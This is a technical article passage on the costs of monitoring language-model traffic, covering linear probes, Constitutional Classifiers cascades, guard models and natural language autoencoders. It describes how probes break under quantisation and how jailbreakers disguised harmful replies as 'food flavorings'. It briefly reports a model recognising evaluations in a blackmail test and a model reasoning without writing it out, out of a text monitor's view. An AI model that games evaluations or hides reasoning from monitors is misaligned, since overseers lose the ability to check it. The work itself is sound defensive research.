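Quantisation makes decoding faster, so operators have a strong reason to apply it to a model that already has a monitor. In *ProbeX*'s tests, storing the weights or the KV cache in 8 bits did not degrade the probes. Neither did AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that choose the compressed weights to limit the damage to the model. But simply rounding each weight to the nearest 4-bit value lowered the AUROC of a privacy probe at layer 20 by 0.23.

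ProbeX's developer also found a quick check for this failure. It compares the probe's direction with the difference between the quantised model's average activations on positive and negative examples. In the broken cases, the similarity between the two directions fell to almost zero. The check separated working probes from broken ones perfectly in 53 tests, but the developer got the idea for it from those same tests. An operator can run it in minutes on the original training examples, without new labels.

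Even without quantisation, a server's activations differ slightly from those used to train the probe. GPUs add numbers in a different order at different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on three models, with batch sizes from 4 to 16 and three number formats. The table shows how often a probe classified the same example differently under two configurations.

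| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same generated text | Different generated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding rarely changed a verdict directly, but it sometimes changed which token the model generated, so the probe then read a different reply. In bf16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of examples, and 25% had at least one different token by position 20. In fp32, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

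These changes don't require refitting the monitor, since they went in both directions about equally often and moved average AUROC by at most 0.05 percentage points. But they can confuse an operator who replays a flagged conversation to see why the monitor raised an alarm. Khatri suggests processing the saved reply again before probing it, instead of generating a new one.

Most of this variation doesn't show up in accuracy, because verdicts that become correct offset those that become wrong. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by 0.31 percentage points, while 2.76% of verdicts changed. The tasks, spam detection and film-review sentiment, were fairly easy. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work on harder examples and have to keep false alarms rare. Operators should therefore measure how often verdicts change on their own servers.

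## What does it cost to monitor all traffic all the time?

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system for screening Claude's traffic added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model, and its replacement adds about 1%. The first system ran separate language models over every conversation. The replacement screens everything with a linear probe and runs a separate model on only about one in 18 exchanges (a prompt and its reply). When the added compute is that small, false alarms can easily be a bigger problem, since each one either denies a user an answer or takes up a reviewer's time.

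### What a separate classifier has to redo

Unlike a probe, a separate classifier has only the text, so it has to process every token itself, read its own weights and build its own KV cache.

In the running example with 32 requests of 4,096 tokens, suppose the classifier is a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B that checks every token as the first copy generates it. Each decode step then requires reading another 15 GB of weights and 17 GB of cache, and takes 19.2 ms instead of 9.6 ms. If both copies share one GPU, their weights leave 48 GB for caches and each token needs twice the cache space, so the largest batch falls from 119 requests to 44.

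Llama-3.2-1B has about 15% as many weights as the 8B model but stores a quarter as much cache per token, so using it as the classifier saves less time than you would expect from its size. Running it at every decode step would add about 2 ms, or 21%, to each step.

A classifier can check several tokens at once, though, because it isn't writing the text. If the second 8B copy waits until each request has 16 new tokens and checks them together, it reads its weights and caches once every 16 steps. Each check takes about 13 ms, or 0.8 ms per decode step, which reduces the overhead from 100% to 8%. However, a user may see up to 16 unchecked tokens unless the server holds them back. Cunningham and colleagues use this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where the classifier also reuses its cache of the prompt.

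This saving doesn't apply to prompts, because the served model also processes them in parallel. For a 4,096-token prompt and a 200-token reply, serving takes about 122 ms of GPU time: 62 ms for prefill and 60 ms for the request's share of 199 decode steps. A second copy of the model that reads the finished conversation once takes another 65 ms. This doubles the FLOPs, as Kramár and colleagues warned it could, but adds 53% to GPU time, or about two thirds with the more realistic utilisation figures used earlier.

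### How Anthropic's overhead fell

Constitutional Classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tunes to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic data generated from a "constitution" of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. In the first generation, one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply. Together they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised Claude's refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

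In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested cheaper ways to screen prompts, including retraining only the last layer of the served model as a classifier and sharing all the layers below it. They trained this layer on about 70,000 prompts and tested it on about 6,500 harmful ones, 2,500 of which came from people trying to break earlier classifiers. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that costs about 25% as much to run as the served model. A linear probe with a moving average performed between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much as the served model.

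The researchers estimate that the retrained layer uses 4.25% as much compute as the served model, and the probe 0.1%. These FLOP counts are illustrative because the true figures depend on confidential details of Claude. The methods rank differently on latency. The retrained layer needs a question added after the prompt, asking whether the prompt is harmful. The served model has to process this extra text, which can delay the first token. A small separate classifier uses more compute than the probe but can run in parallel without delaying the reply.

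None of the attackers had targeted the new detectors directly, so the results say little about how they would hold up once attackers adapted. Cunningham and colleagues tested that in 2026, by paying people to attack four complete systems:

| System | Compute (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Production queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
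| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt because attackers had learned to disguise replies. For instance, they had Claude call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the instruction. The exchange classifier costs 50% more than the first generation because a larger model now reads the replies.

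The compute column is relative to the first generation, not to the served model. If the first generation adds 23.7% to serving compute, the last system adds 3.5% of that amount, or about 0.8% of serving compute. This fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller model.

The savings didn't visibly weaken the defence. There was one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries, compared with the 1.7 expected at the two-classifier cascade's rate, but that gap is too small to show that either system is more robust.

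During a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system scored real traffic and had a refusal rate of 0.05%. That is 87% lower than the original 0.38%, which is the comparison Anthropic makes, and about a third lower than the 0.073% the researchers measured for their own version of the first-generation system.

### The expected cost of a cascade

Every exchange goes through the first stage of a cascade, and some fraction f goes on to the second. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, the expected cost is

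c = c₁ + f·c₂.

In the cascade of two classifiers, the first costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The total is (0.33 + 0.10)·c₂, or 0.43·c₂, where c₂ is the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, matching the share the researchers report, so making the second stage cheaper would save little.

The newest system replaces that first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalates 5.5% of traffic. Its expected compute is 0.055·c₂, about one-eighth of the earlier system's. Replacing the classifier accounts for a factor of 4.3 in this reduction, and the lower escalation rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

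Both results roughly fit the table if running the second classifier on all traffic would cost 64 on the table's scale: 0.43 × 64 is 27.5, close to the table's 27.8, and 0.055 × 64 is 3.5. The researchers also write that the updated second classifier alone costs a third as much as the exchange classifier, which would put its cost at 50. These figures can't all be exact, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the main result.

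The published savings differ because they describe different systems. The 40-fold reduction compares the exchange classifier with the system that uses a probe (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43). In the abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues give a 5.4-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.036% and a test of more than 560,000 queries. All three match the cascade of two classifiers, so the abstract appears to describe the system without probes. It presents the probes as a further experiment. The longer paper also contains a 100-fold figure, measured on a fixed set of red-team conversations against a different baseline, a small classifier run on every exchange.

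When the first stage uses almost no compute, the compute used by the cascade is proportional to the escalation rate. If the rate doubled to 11%, the cascade with a probe would use twice as much compute, whereas doubling the other cascade's rate would add 23%. The rate depends on who uses the service. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a service for chemists might escalate far more than 5.5%. If it escalated everything, the overhead would be about 15% of serving compute, assuming the first generation's 23.7% still applies.

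The formula also explains a result from the 2025 study. When the second stage was as large as the served model, the probe was the best first stage for budgets below 5% of the served model's compute, even though the retrained layer was the better detector. At a 5% budget, a probe that uses 0.1% leaves enough compute to escalate 4.9% of traffic, while a retrained layer that uses 4.25% leaves enough for only 0.75%.

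Users whose exchanges go to the second stage can face a delay that the average compute per exchange doesn't show. The second classifier has none of the first model's KV cache, so when the probe flags an exchange, the classifier has to process the conversation from the beginning. For the 1B classifier and a conversation of about 4,300 tokens, this takes about 10 ms at the H100's peak speed, plus any time in a queue. With 5.5% of exchanges escalated, the median user wouldn't notice, but for an operator who tracks the slowest 5% of responses, all of them could be ones that went through the second stage.

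### Measured delays

Most published comparisons, including McKenzie and colleagues' million-fold saving over language-model monitors, are in FLOPs. The difference in time is much smaller. In the running example, a second copy of the model does 1.8 million times as much arithmetic per token as a linear probe. Running it at every decode step takes only about 7,000 times as long, because launching the probe's kernel takes 1.3 µs no matter how little arithmetic the kernel does.

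Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) measured latency directly in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*. Their probes read every token of the prompt at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, combining the tokens within each layer into one vector and then combining the layers. The simplest of the three versions takes an average or maximum of the activations. The second learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the third uses a small attention network with 35 million parameters. The alternative is to run a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful text, before the served model starts.

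The table shows their timings for 2,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. The last column gives F1 on another safety dataset, WildGuardMix. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Increase | Peak GPU memory | F1 on WildGuardMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 ms | | 6.5 GB | |
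| With pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 12% | 6.5 GB | 82.8% |
| With weighting probe | 30.9 ms | 17% | 6.7 GB | 86.0% |
| With attention probe | 40.3 ms | 52% | 7.0 GB | 88.6% |
| After ToxicChat-T5 (0.8B) | 88.3 ms | 234% | 8.0 GB | |
| After WildGuard (7B) | 100.3 ms | 280% | 21.1 GB | 88.9% |
| After Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 123.2 ms | 366% | 22.8 GB | |

The attention probe nearly matched WildGuard while adding less than a fifth of the delay. The pooling probe, the simplest, was faster still but generalised badly. When the researchers trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, the pooling probe scored 53.3%, against 72.9% for the attention probe and 70.8% for WildGuard. An operator would therefore have to choose between the lowest latency and the best detection.

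These percentages probably wouldn't carry over to a busy server. The researchers ran one prompt at a time, cut prompts off at 512 tokens and generated a single token, so the test measures the time to the first token, not the time for each later one. Software overhead also seems to account for much of the delay. The attention probe has about 1% as many parameters as the served model but made it 52% slower. WildGuard has nine times as many parameters as ToxicChat-T5 but added only 19% more time. With full batches and an optimised engine, the probes' overhead should shrink, and the gap between large and small guard models should widen.

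The guard models also look slower here because each had to finish before the served model started. Running a guard model in parallel with the served model would reduce the delay, but the operator would still need the extra compute and memory.

### Monitors that write text

A linear probe detects only a property that someone chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, but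 a monitor needs only the first model to produce them.

That model writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and each token takes a decode step through a full-size model. In the running example, describing one activation on an otherwise idle GPU takes more than two seconds. Batching helps a lot because the descriptions are short and need little KV cache. With 295 descriptions in progress, each takes about 15 ms of GPU time. The served model needs 0.3 ms of GPU time to generate a token in a batch of 32, so describing a token's activation takes about 50 times as much GPU time as generating the token.

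Monitoring adds even more overhead for prompts. The served model can process 4,096 prompt tokens in 62 ms, but describing one activation for each would take about a minute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, even for a single transcript. They also rule out reading every token of a production reinforcement learning run, though linear probes might scale to one. Training also takes substantial compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours.

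Researchers can save time by reading only some of the tokens. To test whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript. In one test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, this method found fewer signs of recognition than appeared in the model's written reply. The reply was thousands of tokens long, and the sample mostly missed the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion. If a passage makes up 1% of a reply, 50 random tokens miss it entirely about 60% of the time.

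A cascade can select conversations for closer reading. Reading 50 activations takes about 0.8 seconds of GPU time. In the example with a 4,096-token prompt and a 200-token reply, doing this for the 5.5% of exchanges that a first classifier flags would add 35% to the GPU time for serving. Doing it only for the 0.05% that a second classifier also flags would add 0.3%.

Operators have a growing reason to pay for monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text classifier to find. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. But when a natural language autoencoder describes activations in text, it can include false details, so a person or another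 model has to work out which parts to believe.

### Is a probe's cost negligible?

Cunningham and colleagues describe the overhead of a probe as "effectively zero". This is fair for arithmetic. A probe that reads every layer of a large model needs a few hundred thousand FLOPs per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

A probe's effect on latency and throughput is larger than its share of the arithmetic, but still small. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads all layers, because using fewer made it less accurate. In the running example, such a probe adds arithmetic equal to 0.002% of the model's. If each layer needs its own kernel, the 32 launches take 42 µs, or 0.4% of a decode step with 32 requests. This assumes that the server can read activations while still using CUDA graphs. Giving them up can nearly triple the time per token. The probe also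 saves memory, since its weights take up 262 KB, compared with 2.5 GB for the 1B classifier and 16 GB for the 8B one.

Building a probe monitor takes significant engineering work. The contributions section of *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists three core developers of the probe and 14 people who worked on infrastructure for probes and classifiers. People also spent about 1,700 hours attacking the finished system. A separate classifier needs some of the same work, but it takes only text as input, so an operator can run it on an ordinary server and keep it when the served model changes. A probe depends on the internals of the serving engine and may need refitting after a model update.

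### The cost of false alarms

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring prevents harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. Both have a cost each time the monitor is wrong, and FLOP counts don't include that cost.

Suppose the running example serves a million exchanges a day, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 200-token reply. Serving them takes 34 GPU-hours at the hardware's peak speeds, or about 67 with the more realistic utilisation figures. Running a single-layer linear probe on every token takes about 20 seconds of GPU time a day. The next table shows how long people would need to review the alarms if each takes five minutes.

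| Share of exchanges reviewed | Where the rate comes from | Reviews per day | Time needed per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | Refusals by Anthropic's system with a probe | 500 | 42 hours |
| 0.38% | Extra refusals by the first generation | 3,800 | 317 hours |
| 1% | False positive rate in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison | 10,000 | 833 hours |
| 5.5% | Everything Anthropic's probe escalates | 55,000 | 4,583 hours |

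Even at the lowest rate, reviewing the alarms takes more person-hours than serving the model at peak speed takes GPU-hours. Reviewers would spend most of that time on harmless exchanges. If ten of the million exchanges are harmful and the monitor catches all of them, 490 of its 500 alarms are false.

As a second model, the 1B classifier could check all 55,000 escalated exchanges in about nine minutes of GPU time, and people would need to review only what remained. A second model can also improve the decision. In Anthropic's system, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores, and the two tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, this combination stopped more attacks than the probe alone, the classifier alone, or two separate classifiers together.

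Anthropic's system automatically refuses flagged requests, so a false alarm blocks a user's harmless request. The first stage escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, so the operator can set a low threshold without blocking 5.5% of traffic.

A system that uses less compute can cost more if it raises more alarms for people to review. The cascade of two classifiers refused 0.036% of production queries, compared with 0.05% for the system with a probe. At a million exchanges a day, the system with a probe would raise 140 more alarms, which would take almost 12 hours to review. If Anthropic's overhead percentages applied to the running example, it would save between two and four GPU-hours. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so the difference in refusals may not be due to the probe. But an operator who sends every alarm to a person would have to measure that difference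 before concluding that the probe saves money.
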